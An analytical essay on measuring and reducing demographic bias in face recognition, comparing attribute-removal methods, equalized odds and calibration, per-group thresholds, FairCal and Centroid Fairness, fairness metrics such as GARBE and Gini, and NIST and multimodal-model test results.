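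Even a fresh attacker can miss gender information that remains in the embeddings if it is the wrong kind of model. Linear erasure, which removes everything a weighted sum could use to predict gender, reduced a linear attacker's score from 65.1% to 48.0%. A neural network still scored 96.0% on the same embeddings, compared with 95.8% before the erasure.

The attacker's training data also matters. In the main comparison, attackers trained on one collection of photographs and predicted attributes in others. Öztürk and colleagues therefore split each test collection into two halves with no people in common, and trained new attackers on one half to attack the other. For gender, the attackers' accuracy stayed at 51.7% against one near-chance setting of TEMPER but rose to 53.6% against another. For ethnicity, accuracy rose above the near-chance limit against every setting tested, and the two best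 settings allowed 28.7% and 30.0%. Against a looser setting, with a true match rate of 95.0%, it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, more than twice the chance level of 25%. The 79.6% in the table therefore applies to hiding ethnicity from an attacker with less suitable training data than a thief who could label some of the stolen embeddings would have.

### What removal does to the error rates

Independence affects the two kinds of error differently. The two embeddings in a randomly chosen non-mated pair are separate draws. If women's and men's embeddings have the same distribution, a pair of women, a pair of men, and a mixed pair are all equally likely to have similar embeddings, so the false match rate (FMR) is the same for all three at any threshold.

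The false non-match rate (FNMR) depends on how much a person's embedding varies between photographs, which the distribution of single embeddings doesn't determine. For example, a system could give each woman one random embedding for all her photographs but give men a new random embedding, drawn from the same distribution, for every photograph. Nobody could infer a new person's sex from a single embedding, yet the system would recognize every woman and almost no men.

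TEMPER's results fit this reasoning. Öztürk and colleagues compared groups at a shared threshold that gave an overall FMR of about 1 in 1,000, with settings that left leakage at 57.0% for gender and 36.2% for ethnicity. Before removal, the FMR was 1.8 times as high for women as for men, and about five times as high for Asian as for Caucasian people. Removal lowered these ratios to about 1.1 and 1.6. The FMR fell to 0.97 per thousand for women and 0.89 for men, close to the overall rate, which includes mixed-sex pairs. The recognizer therefore no longer confused people of the same sex much more often than people of different sexes.

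The FNMR rose in every group. The overall rate went from 2.3% to about 5.8% with gender removed and about 5.0% with ethnicity removed. Removing gender also widened the gap between women and men. Women's FNMR ended at 7.8% and men's at 4.5%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Before removal, women's FNMR was about 1.9 times men's, and since the overall rate of 2.3% lay between the two, the gap was at most about 2 points. The ratio fell slightly, to 1.7. Men's FNMR after removal was higher than women's had been before it.

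The FMRs may have equalized at least partly because the recognizer got worse, rather than because gender was hidden. Shortening the embedding to 22 numbers without using gender labels also brought women's and men's FMRs close together, at a higher overall FNMR than TEMPER's.

### A theorem in favour of removal

Zhao and Gordon, who proved that parity forces errors when base rates differ, also proved a result that seems to support the fairness motive. For any yes-or-no predictor, the overall error rates e_A and e_B of two groups satisfy

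|e_A − e_B| ≤ n_A + n_B + d + r

Here n_A and n_B are the error rates of the best possible decision rule for each group, and d is the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions. The term r is how often the two best rules disagree, measured on whichever group gives the lower rate.

The proof replaces one group with the other in steps. A predictor's error rate in a group differs by at most n from the rate at which it disagrees with that group's best rule. Switching to the other group's best rule changes that rate of disagreement by at most r, and switching to the other group's features changes it by at most d. If the best rules are nearly perfect and nearly the same, making the features alike must also make the error rates similar.

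In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on census incomes, the heaviest penalty removed most of the parity gap but only reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates from 11.5 to 11.2 points.

For face verification, the features are the two embeddings in a pair. The best rules for different groups are probably similar but unlikely to be identical, since the same similarity score can be stronger evidence of a match in one ancestry group than in another. They would disagree mainly about pairs with borderline scores.

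The distance d is a bigger problem. With two groups of equal size, the best possible attacker has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2, so an attacker who reaches 57.0% shows that d is at least 14 percentage points. A pair of embeddings reveals at least as much as one, so the theorem allows women's and men's error rates to differ by 14 points or more, far beyond the gaps in TEMPER's results. Even an attacker accuracy of 52.5% allows a difference of 5 points. If the groups have different shares of mated pairs, an accurate matcher accepts more pairs from one group, and d is at least as large as the difference in match rates. Making d small then requires equal match rates, which force the matcher to make errors.

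Removal can also raise n_A and n_B, because it discards information about identity. On a test with equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, TEMPER's error rates after removing gender would give an overall error of about 3.9% for women and 2.3% for men, a gap of 1.6 points, compared with about 1 point at most before removal. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit, but someone removing gender for fairness would expect the gap to shrink. A developer who wants equal error rates can instead train for them directly, without removing sex from the embeddings.

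## Equalized odds and balanced error rates as alternatives

A matcher that never errs satisfies equalized odds, because its false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are zero in every group. Base rates don't affect this, since FMR is computed only over pairs of different people and FNMR only over pairs of the same person. This holds even for the groups of 10 and 100 people, whose base rates were 1 in 19 and 1 in 199.

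Equalized odds also suits matchers that are accurate but imperfect. If no group has an error rate above 1%, no two groups' rates can differ by more than 1 percentage point. As a matcher improves, its largest possible violation of equalized odds shrinks, whereas its violation of demographic parity approaches the difference between the groups' base rates. But the ratio between two error rates can stay large. False match rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, yet the system accepts strangers 100 times as often in the first group.

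### Equal false matches or equal true matches

Equalized odds combines two conditions that an operator can also apply separately. Predictive equality requires only equal FMRs, and equal opportunity requires only equal true match rates. Each allows the other rate to differ between groups. A matcher with an FMR of 0.1% for both sexes satisfies predictive equality even if it recognizes 99% of men and 60% of women.

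On a phone, the owner makes nearly all the attempts, so people mostly notice differences in the true match rate. People in a group with a lower rate have to type their passcodes more often. Differences in the false match rate are harder to notice but arguably worse, since strangers can more easily unlock the phones of people in a group with a higher rate, and those people have no fallback once a stranger is in.

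At a border gate, a false non-match leaves an honest traveller facing a queue and an officer's questions, so fairness to travellers favours equal true match rates. A false match helps someone using another person's passport. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel would give equal FMRs more weight at a border, where they consider false matches critical, and equal FNMRs more weight at a bank's cash machine. Their view of the border makes sense for security, because a group with a high FMR is the easiest for an impostor to exploit.

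For criminal searches, Salvador and colleagues prioritize equal false match rates (FMRs) across groups. A false match can lead to a false arrest, and some groups already face more police scrutiny and violence than others. A missed match usually benefits the person the police are looking for. However, if an investigator always receives 50 candidates, whatever their scores, the search doesn't use a threshold, so an FMR measured at a threshold doesn't directly describe it.

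### One threshold or several

Error rates depend on the threshold, and most systems use one threshold for everyone. Researchers often compare groups at separate thresholds, which can hide the gap in error rates that users would experience.

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel demonstrated this with two invented systems and three invented groups. The groups had similar score distributions in the fair system, but in the unfair one some groups' scores were systematically lower for both mated and non-mated pairs. The table shows the FNMRs at a single threshold, chosen to give a particular FMR on a mixture of all the groups.

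| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair system, overall FMR 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Fair system, overall FMR 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Unfair system, overall FMR 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Unfair system, overall FMR 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | 9.2% | 30.4% |

They then plotted each group's FNMR against its FMR as the threshold varied. (The better-known ROC curve shows the same information with the true match rate in place of the FNMR.) All six curves overlapped, so the unfair system looked as fair as the other one. The curves don't show the threshold at which each point occurs. Adding the same amount to every score in one group wouldn't change its curve, but at a fixed threshold the group would have more false matches and fewer false non-matches.

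The gaps between men's and women's true match rates that Dhar and colleagues reported for PASS have the same weakness, because each sex had its own threshold. Accuracies calculated at each group's own best threshold also have it, and *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* warns against them. In its tests, replacing a 50-layer network with a 100-layer one reduced the spread of such accuracies across four ethnic groups from 0.93 to 0.67 points, but raised inequality in the FMR at a single threshold from 0.64 to 0.88, on a scale from 0 (equal rates) to 1 (one group has all the false matches).

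Separate curves are still useful because they show how well a recognizer could perform on each group if the operator could choose the threshold for that group. This raises the question of whether operators should use a different threshold for each group.

Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?*, argued for setting a separate threshold for each group. With one threshold for eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity, some groups' false match rates (FMRs) were far from the intended rate, and women's were mostly too high. Separate thresholds brought the deviations close to zero. The follow-up paper *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) gives the example of a system sold with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, which would rise to 1 in 7,500 if all its users were Asian women. The advertised rate holds only if the users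 have the same mix of groups as the data on which the vendor set the threshold.

Separate thresholds can also improve overall accuracy, though not reliably. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, tested them on a recognizer called AdaFace. At an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000, the true match rate rose from 70.8% to 74.1% on one benchmark but only from 87.3% to 87.4% on another.

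There are several arguments against separate thresholds:

- The system has to know each person's group. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* calls this impractical for most uses, even though it shows that the method works.
- Software that guesses the group adds errors of its own, as De Freitas Pereira and Marcel point out. Suppose it mislabels the sex in 1% of photographs, independently, and the matcher rejects every mixed pair. The matcher would then miss almost 2% of mated pairs for this reason alone.
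- One threshold per group can equalize one error rate but usually not both. It equalizes both only if the groups' curves meet, as they did in the invented systems.
- Two people with the same score would get different decisions because of their sex or race. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel consider this possibly unethical.

American employment law calls the last of these disparate treatment and distinguishes it from disparate impact, in which a rule that ignores group membership produces unequal outcomes. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain that reducing one can worsen the other. They cite a 2009 case in which New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was illegal.

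Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a single threshold ignores the fact that the same score can be stronger evidence of a match in one group than in another. Brown and Russell agree but think group thresholds are too crude, because the meaning of a score also varies within each group. They instead adjust the score according to where the two faces lie among all the embeddings, without using group labels.

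Whichever policy an operator chooses, the evaluation should use the thresholds that the system uses. For most systems, that means one threshold for everyone.

### Making the better-served group worse off

A developer can equalize error rates without helping anybody. Suppose a matcher has an FMR of 0.1% in both groups but misses 1% of mated pairs in group A and 4% in group B. If the developer discarded a random 3% of the declared matches in group A, that group's true match rate would fall from 99% to about 96%, the same as group B's, and its FMR would barely change. The system would then reject about three more of every hundred genuine users in group A and no fewer in group B.

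Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to losses that don't improve results for the disadvantaged group, and blame measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. They accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified but argue that this is rare in practice.

Their remedy is to set a minimum standard for every group. For face matching, an operator could require an FMR of at most 0.1% and an FNMR of at most 2% in each group. Group A already meets this standard, and making the matcher less accurate for group A wouldn't help group B meet it, so the developer has to improve the matcher for group B.

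This is a good objection to treating equality as the only goal, but it doesn't favour demographic parity. A developer can reach equalized odds by removing errors, whereas parity often requires adding them.

Brown and Russell looked for levelling down in face verification. They measured how often a mated pair scored higher than a non-mated one in each group, and tested whether corrections improved this figure for every group. Across nine combinations of recognizer and benchmark, the simplest version of their own method improved it for every group in five, while two earlier methods never did. Separate group thresholds couldn't improve it for any group, because moving a threshold doesn't change which pairs score higher.

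They also recommend reporting results for the worst-served group, so a buyer can judge whether the system is good enough for everyone. This is more useful than reporting only the gap between groups, but the choice of measure still matters. With one recognizer, another version of their method raised the figure for Asian faces, the worst-served group, from 94.2% to 96.0% without lowering it for any other group. Yet the overall true match rate at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 fell from 49.6% to 46.6%. The method improved the ranking of pairs in general, but not at the strict setting an operator might use.

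### Equal error rates and calibration

Equalized odds also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Suppose a matcher has an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 1% in both groups, and the base rates are again 1 in 19 and 1 in 199. The next table shows the results per 1,000 mated pairs.

| | Base rate 1 in 19 | Base rate 1 in 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mated pairs | 18,000 | 198,000 |
| Correct matches | 990 | 990 |
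| False matches | 18 | 198 |
| Declared matches that are right | 98.2% | 83.3% |

The error rates are equal, but about one in 56 declared matches is wrong in the first group, compared with one in six in the second.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If p is the base rate and v is the share of declared matches that are right, then

FMR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNMR)

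If v and the FNMR are both equal across the groups, the FMRs must be proportional to p/(1 − p), which is 1/18 in one group and 1/198 in the other. The second group's FMR must therefore be one eleventh of the first's. Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and the tool's high-risk labels were about equally reliable for both groups, its error rates had to differ between them.

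Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities. Let x be the average score of mated pairs and y the average score of non-mated pairs, and suppose that both averages are the same in every group. If the scores are calibrated, the average over all pairs in a group equals its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). In the example, y would have to equal both (1 − x)/18 and (1 − x)/198, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning that the system is perfect. They also proved that a system can come close to satisfying all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

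One reply is that under equalized odds a match has the same evidential weight in both groups. A declared match is 0.99/0.001 = 990 times as likely for a mated pair as for a non-mated one, so it multiplies the odds that a pair is mated by 990 in either group. The odds rise from 1:18 to 55:1 in the first group and from 1:198 to 5:1 in the second. The final odds differ because the starting odds do, and in this example the starting odds reflect only how many people's photographs we compared.

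The conflict also fades as the matcher improves. With an FMR of one in a million and the same FNMR, a declared match would be right 99.998% of the time in the first group and 99.98% in the second. But the problem remains when mated pairs are extremely rare. If only one pair in a million were mated, about half the declared matches would be wrong even at this FMR.

The 83.3% still matters despite both replies, because someone deciding whether to question a suspect needs to know how often a match is right. Salvador and colleagues worry that if the same stated probability means different things for different groups, police and judges will start taking race into account. But an operator can deal with this by combining the match with the relevant base rate, without making the matcher's error rates unequal. The conflict with calibration doesn't support demographic parity, because parity conflicts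 with calibration too.

### FairCal and Centroid Fairness

In 2021, Salvador and colleagues proposed FairCal, which aims for calibration and equal FMRs and gives up on equal true match rates. Ordinary calibration can't change the FMRs. It converts every score to a probability by the same rising curve, so a threshold on the probability accepts the same pairs as a threshold on the score. FairCal uses many curves:

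1. It sorts the embeddings of a calibration set into 100 clusters of similar faces, without using group labels.
2. For each cluster, it collects the pairs with at least one face in it and fits a curve that converts their scores to probabilities of a match.
3. For a new pair, it finds the cluster of each face. If both are in the same cluster, it uses that cluster's curve. Otherwise, it averages the results of the two curves, giving more weight to the cluster with more pairs.
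4. It compares the resulting probability with one threshold for everyone.

The method helped weak recognizers most. With FaceNet, an older network, the true match rate at an overall FMR of 1% rose from 58.9% to 69.2%, and the largest difference between a group's FMR and the overall rate fell from 7.5 to 1.8 points. With the stronger ArcFace, the true match rate rose only from 90.11% to 90.14%, and the largest difference fell from 1.51 to 1.46 points. Erasing demographic information from the same ArcFace embeddings with PASS lowered the true match rate to 85.3% and increased the largest difference to 2.0 points.

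In Brown and Russell's tests of newer recognizers, FairCal improved every group in three of the nine combinations. It also needs calibration data that resembles the pairs it will be used on. If half the calibration pairs are mated, a pair that FairCal rates 99% likely to match would have only a 33% chance of matching in a group where 1 in 199 pairs is mated.

Conti and Clémençon (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems*, aim at both error rates. Their method, Centroid Fairness, adjusts embeddings so that every group's scores follow the pattern of a reference group:

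1. It averages each person's embeddings in a labelled training set to get a centroid, a single point that represents the person.
2. It scores each photograph against the person's own centroid and against those of other people in the same group. These scores stand in for mated and non-mated pairs, and there are far fewer of them to compute.
3. It finds each score's rank among scores of the same kind in its group. The target is the score with the same rank in the reference group. If 1% of mated scores in one group fall below 0.4, and 1% in the reference group fall below 0.5, the target for 0.4 is 0.5.
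4. It trains a small network to change the embeddings, and adjusts the centroids, so that the new scores come close to their targets. Scores in the tails, which determine error rates at strict thresholds, get extra weight.

Once trained, the network needs no group labels, and the same threshold applies to everyone. Conti and Clémençon tested the method on four ethnic groups, using ArcFace embeddings. They used Caucasian people as the reference group because recognizers often work best for that group. The table compares the method with a version of PASS that removes racial information. "Average" means the geometric mean of the groups' rates.

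| | ArcFace | With PASS | With Centroid Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FMR 1 in 10,000: FNMR | 6.2% | 18.6% | 6.1% |
| Highest group FMR, relative to average | 2.68 | 2.77 | 2.04 |
| Highest group FNMR, relative to average | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Overall FMR 1 in a million: FNMR | 23.2% | 43.8% | 23.3% |
| Highest group FMR, relative to average | 3.75 | 3.42 | 2.37 |
| Highest group FNMR, relative to average | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.16 |

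Centroid Fairness reduced both kinds of inequality with almost no loss of overall accuracy, while PASS tripled the FNMR at the looser setting. But even after the Centroid Fairness correction, the worst-affected group still had about twice the average FMR. On a second test set, with groups defined by skin tone, Centroid Fairness cut the relative FMR from 3.15 to 1.51 at an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000, but the FNMR rose from 26.7% to 28.7%.

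It also made the best-served group worse off. On the training data, FNMRs at a given threshold fell for Asian and Indian people but rose for Caucasian people, whose scores were supposed to be the target for everyone else. Other groups gained, so this wasn't levelling down for no benefit. But an operator who wanted a minimum standard for every group would need each group's error rates, which the ratios in the table don't provide.

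## How gaps in error rates are measured, and how large they are now

A recognizer tested on eight groups has a false match rate (FMR) and a false non-match rate (FNMR) for each group, which makes sixteen error rates. Buyers can't easily rank a hundred recognizers on sixteen numbers each, so researchers have proposed several formulas that condense the numbers into one. Two formulas can rank the same recognizers in opposite orders.

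### From many error rates to one score

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed the first such score for biometrics, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR). At a given threshold,

FDR = 1 − (α × A + (1 − α) × B)

A is the largest difference in FMR between any two groups, and B is the largest difference in FNMR. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false matches count. A score of 1 means no gap.

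They tried the score on their invented unfair system with three groups. At an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000, its FNMRs are 1.6%, 9.2% and 30.4%, so B is 0.304 − 0.016 = 0.288. The printed FMRs are 0.002, 0.000 and 0.000, so A is 0.002. With equal weights,

FDR = 1 − (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.288) = 0.855

The fair system scores 0.999 at the same setting. The unfair system's score also depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 0.963 at an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000 to 0.750 at 1 in 100,000.

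The 0.002 is probably a misprint for 0.0002. If each group supplied a third of the non-mated pairs, one group with an FMR of 0.002 would by itself raise the overall rate to almost 7 in 10,000. But using 0.0002 instead changes the score only from 0.855 to 0.856. The FNMR gap determines almost the entire score, even though α = 0.5 appears to weight the two gaps equally. An evaluator would have to set α above 0.99 to make them contribute equally.

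Researchers at NIST proposed the Inequity Rate (IR) in 2021, which uses ratios instead of differences:

IR = A^α × B^(1 − α)

Here A is the highest group FMR divided by the lowest, and B is the same ratio for the FNMR. The IR is 1 when there is no gap and has no upper limit. In the invented unfair system, B is 0.304/0.016 = 19, but A cannot be calculated because the lowest printed FMR is zero.

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested both scores on 126 real algorithms. They copied the error rates by hand from an annex to NIST's 2019 report, which gives each algorithm's FMR and FNMR for eight groups in American police mugshots. They found both scores hard to interpret and proposed three criteria for a better one:

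- FMR gaps and FNMR gaps should both affect the score to an intuitive degree at realistic error rates.
- The score should have recognizable reference points, such as a minimum and a maximum.
- It should be possible to calculate the score when a group has no errors.

The FDR fails the first criterion because operators nearly always set thresholds that make the FMR far smaller than the FNMR. The IR fails the other two.

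Howard and colleagues' alternative is the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n groups with error rates e₁ to eₙ, the coefficient is

G = n/(n − 1) × (sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × sum of all eᵢ)

It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. GARBE is the weighted average of the coefficients for the two error rates:

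GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

The next table applies the three scores to invented recognizers, each tested on two groups, with α = 0.5.

| | Recognizer 1 | Recognizer 2 | Recognizer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR in the two groups | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 in both | 0 and 1 in 10,000 |
| FNMR in the two groups | 1% in both | 1% and 2% | 1% in both |
| FDR (1 is best) | 0.99996 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |
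| IR (1 is best) | 3.2 | 1.4 | infinite |
| GARBE (0 is best) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Recognizer 1 accepts strangers ten times as often in one group as in the other, yet its FDR is almost perfect. It ranks as fairer than recognizer 2 on the FDR but as less fair on the other two scores. Recognizer 3 differs from recognizer 1 only in having no observed false matches in its first group. That zero makes the IR infinite but raises GARBE only from 0.41 to 0.50.

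Neither GARBE nor the IR reflects how large the error rates are overall. If every error rate became a thousand times smaller, both scores would stay the same, although the gap would hardly matter any more. Both are also undefined for a recognizer that makes no errors, because they divide zero by zero, so an evaluator has to assign it a perfect score by convention.

Howard and colleagues also argue that criteria based on separation (equalized odds) don't suit face recognition, because the quantity to predict is facial similarity, which is often hard to establish independently of the recognizer. This objection is odd because they also propose GARBE, which is calculated from gaps in FMR and FNMR. Both rates depend on whether two photographs really show the same person, and a gap in either violates equalized odds.

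### What the international standard requires

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) lists two summary measures that the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 mandates, the Gini coefficient and the maximum over the geometric mean. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* describes the standard slightly differently, saying that evaluators must report differences and ratios for both error rates but that no single score is prescribed. The two accounts are compatible if the standard requires several summaries of each error rate but has no formula that combines the FMR and FNMR. Keeping the two error rates separate seems right, since the relative harm of each error depends on the use.

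The maximum over the geometric mean is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) If three groups have an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and a fourth has 1 in 10,000, the worst rate is 5.6 times the geometric mean. If three groups have 1 in 10,000 and the fourth has 1 in 100,000, it is only 1.8 times the geometric mean. The simple ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is 10 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether one group is served unusually badly or unusually well. Both measures become infinite when one group has no errors and another has some.

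### Which pairs to compare, and how many

Evaluators usually calculate a group's FMR only from pairs of strangers within that group. NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. One reason is that if pairs from different groups were included, the result would depend on who else was in the test. Suppose groups A and B each have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 within the group, photographs from different groups never match, and 80% of the people in the test belong to group A and 20% to group B. A photograph from group A would match a random stranger's 0.8 times in 10,000, and one from group B only 0.2 times. The two groups' FMRs would appear to differ fourfold only because the groups differ in size.

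The assumption that mixed pairs never match is nearly true. In searches of a large gallery, NIST found that two people from different groups were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to be falsely matched than two people from the same group. But NIST's groups came from widely separated regions, and algorithms would probably confuse people from neighbouring regions more often.

False matches are also so rare at realistic thresholds that small tests can't measure them. The RFW benchmark has only 3,000 non-mated pairs for each of its four groups. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, each group would produce three false matches on average, and at 1 in 10,000, fewer than one.

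Suppose a recognizer has an FMR of 1 in 1,000 in all four groups and is tested on 3,000 independent pairs from each. In about 18% of such tests, at least one group would have no false matches by chance, which would make any ratio to that group infinite. In about half, one of two given groups would have at least twice as many false matches as the other. A published "twofold gap" from a test this size is very weak evidence of unfairness. Finding no false matches in a group is weak evidence too, because each group has a 5% chance of producing none.

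An evaluator needs 100 million non-mated pairs in each group to expect 100 false matches per group at an FMR of one in a million. About 14,000 people with one photograph each can supply that many, because every person can be compared with every other. These pairs aren't independent, because they share photographs. An organisation with government data can still run a test of this size, but few academic benchmarks come close to it.

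### The gaps in NIST's tests

NIST's current one-to-one demographics page, whose tables date from March 2025, compares high-quality frontal portraits from fifty groups, defined by five regions, five age groups and two sexes. Each algorithm has one threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. For each algorithm, the table lists the lowest and highest group FMR, the ratio between them, the Gini coefficient and several other summaries. It also gives separate ratios for women against men, for people over 65 against those aged 20 to 35, and for three other regions against Eastern Europe. Readers can therefore see which groups are responsible for a bad summary score.

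In his June 2026 lecture, Grother showed results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, with the threshold set for the same nominal FMR. The FMR was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. (Another chart in the lecture puts the Polish men's rate at 1 in 24,000.) The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest and about 460 times the nominal rate. The FDR for the Nigerian women and Polish men would still be 0.993 if their FNMRs were equal.

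NIST also tests searches. Its measure of false alarms is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody at or above the threshold. The design, as NIST described it in December 2025, was as follows:

- The gallery held 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 adults.
- The searches used 858,098 better-quality photographs from immigration applications. Some of the people were in the gallery and some were not.
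- There were eight groups, made up of women and men born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents.
- Each algorithm had one threshold, set so that Eastern European women had an FPIR of 0.2%.

The gaps varied widely between algorithms. For one algorithm that NIST highlights, no group's FPIR was more than about three times that of Eastern European women. For another, East Asian women's FPIR was about 200 times that of Eastern European women. At that setting, roughly 40% of searches for an East Asian woman who wasn't in the gallery would have returned somebody else.

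Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. The more people a search can confuse someone with, the more likely a false match becomes. If an algorithm simply compares the searched face with each of N people from the same group, and confusions with other groups are negligible, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is small, the FPIR is close to N × FMR, so NIST divides the FPIR by the number of people in the group to estimate an "implied FMR". This reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The exact formula gives about 76-fold, because an FPIR of 40% is too large for the approximation to be accurate. For West African women the correction widens the gap, because only 10,675 of them were in the gallery. In one highlighted result, their FPIR is 19 times that of Eastern European women, which implies an FMR about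 50 times as high. These estimates can be badly wrong for algorithms that don't compare the face with every gallery entry.

FNMR gaps are much smaller than FMR gaps in contemporary algorithms, according to NIST, which finds higher false positive rates among women, Asian and African people, the old and the very young. But Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have low FMRs for Chinese faces, which suggests that developers can reduce the gaps with suitable training data. NIST attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. An airport can fix some of those problems without changing the algorithm.

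Most algorithms still have demographic gaps, as they did in 2019, although some developers have reduced theirs. NIST advises knowing the particular algorithm and setting the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate.

### Multimodal language models

Some developers now use general-purpose AI models to compare faces. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* tested nine open models that accept both images and text and have two to eight billion parameters. It showed each model two photographs at a time and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to show the same person. It excluded one model from the analysis because that model gave only two different scores.

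FaceLLM-8B, the only one of these models specially trained on faces, was the most accurate. Its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are equal, was 5.1% on a sample of 10,000 comparisons from the IJB-C benchmark. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, it recognized only 24.0% of mated pairs. The ordinary ArcFace network that Öztürk and colleagues used recognized 97.6% at that FMR on the same benchmark, though not on the same sample. FaceLLM-8B's EER was much higher on RFW, at 29.5%, probably because RFW has fewer images of each person to average over. All of these models are small, so the results may not apply to the largest current ones.

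On RFW, African faces had the highest equal error rate (EER) with all eight remaining models. FaceLLM-8B's EER was 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian faces. On IJB-C, Caucasian faces had the highest EER with five of the eight models. These figures use a separate threshold for each group.

At a single threshold, the gap on RFW was larger. FaceLLM-8B's highest and lowest group FMRs differed by 47.8 percentage points and a factor of 4.76, so they were about 61% and 13%. Accepting 61% of strangers in one group makes the model unusable for that group, regardless of its summary score.

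### When the measures disagree

The same benchmark shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives results for three of the models on IJB-C, covering four ethnic groups. Each model's threshold is set at its overall EER. The worst group's FMR is calculated from the published difference and ratio.

| | FaceLLM-8B | Idefics3-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall EER | 5.1% | 11.2% | 33.7% |
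| Highest minus lowest group FMR | 2.0 points | 3.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Highest divided by lowest | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Highest over geometric mean | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| Worst group's FMR | about 6% | about 12% | about 40% |

Among all eight models, FaceLLM-8B ranks first for fairness by the difference, fourth by the ratio, fifth by the Gini coefficient and seventh by the maximum over the geometric mean. Qwen2-VL-2B has the best ratio and Gini coefficient, but it wrongly accepts about 30% of strangers even in its best group. FaceLLM-8B has a lower FMR in its worst group than either other model in the table has in its best group, so choosing Qwen2-VL-2B over FaceLLM-8B for its fairness would mean a higher FMR for every group.

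These measures don't penalize a recognizer for correct answers, as demographic parity does, but they too can give a good score to a model that guesses at random. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the best Gini coefficient at the EER threshold, yet its EER was 49.2%, and guessing would give 50%.

Whether a model appears to become fairer at a stricter threshold can also depend on the measure. When FaceLLM-8B's overall FMR on IJB-C fell from 10% to 0.1%, the difference between its highest and lowest group FMRs fell from 4.2 percentage points to 0.2, while its Gini coefficient rose from 0.099 to 0.387. The absolute gap narrowed because false matches became rare in every group, but the Gini coefficient rose because the few that remained were spread less evenly across groups.

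Some of the most extreme scores come from only a few errors. At the strictest setting on RFW, the model Valley2 had a Gini coefficient of 0.5, which looks like severe inequality, and a difference that rounded to zero. If it scored all 3,000 non-mated pairs in each of the four groups, these figures are possible only if two groups had one false match each and the other two had none, for a total of two errors in 12,000 comparisons.

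The benchmark's Gini coefficient also depends on the number of groups, n, because the benchmark leaves out the factor n/(n − 1). The coefficient therefore can't exceed 0.75 for four ethnic groups or 0.5 for two genders. The benchmark concludes that gender gaps were smaller than ethnicity gaps for every model, but in its own results Idefics3-8B had a higher coefficient for gender (0.089) than for ethnicity (0.064) at the EER threshold. With the factor restored, the gender coefficient is higher for four of the eight models.

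Dedicated face recognition models have the same problem. In the August 2026 paper on contrastive learning, switching to a 100-layer network could count as either improving or reducing fairness, depending on the measure.

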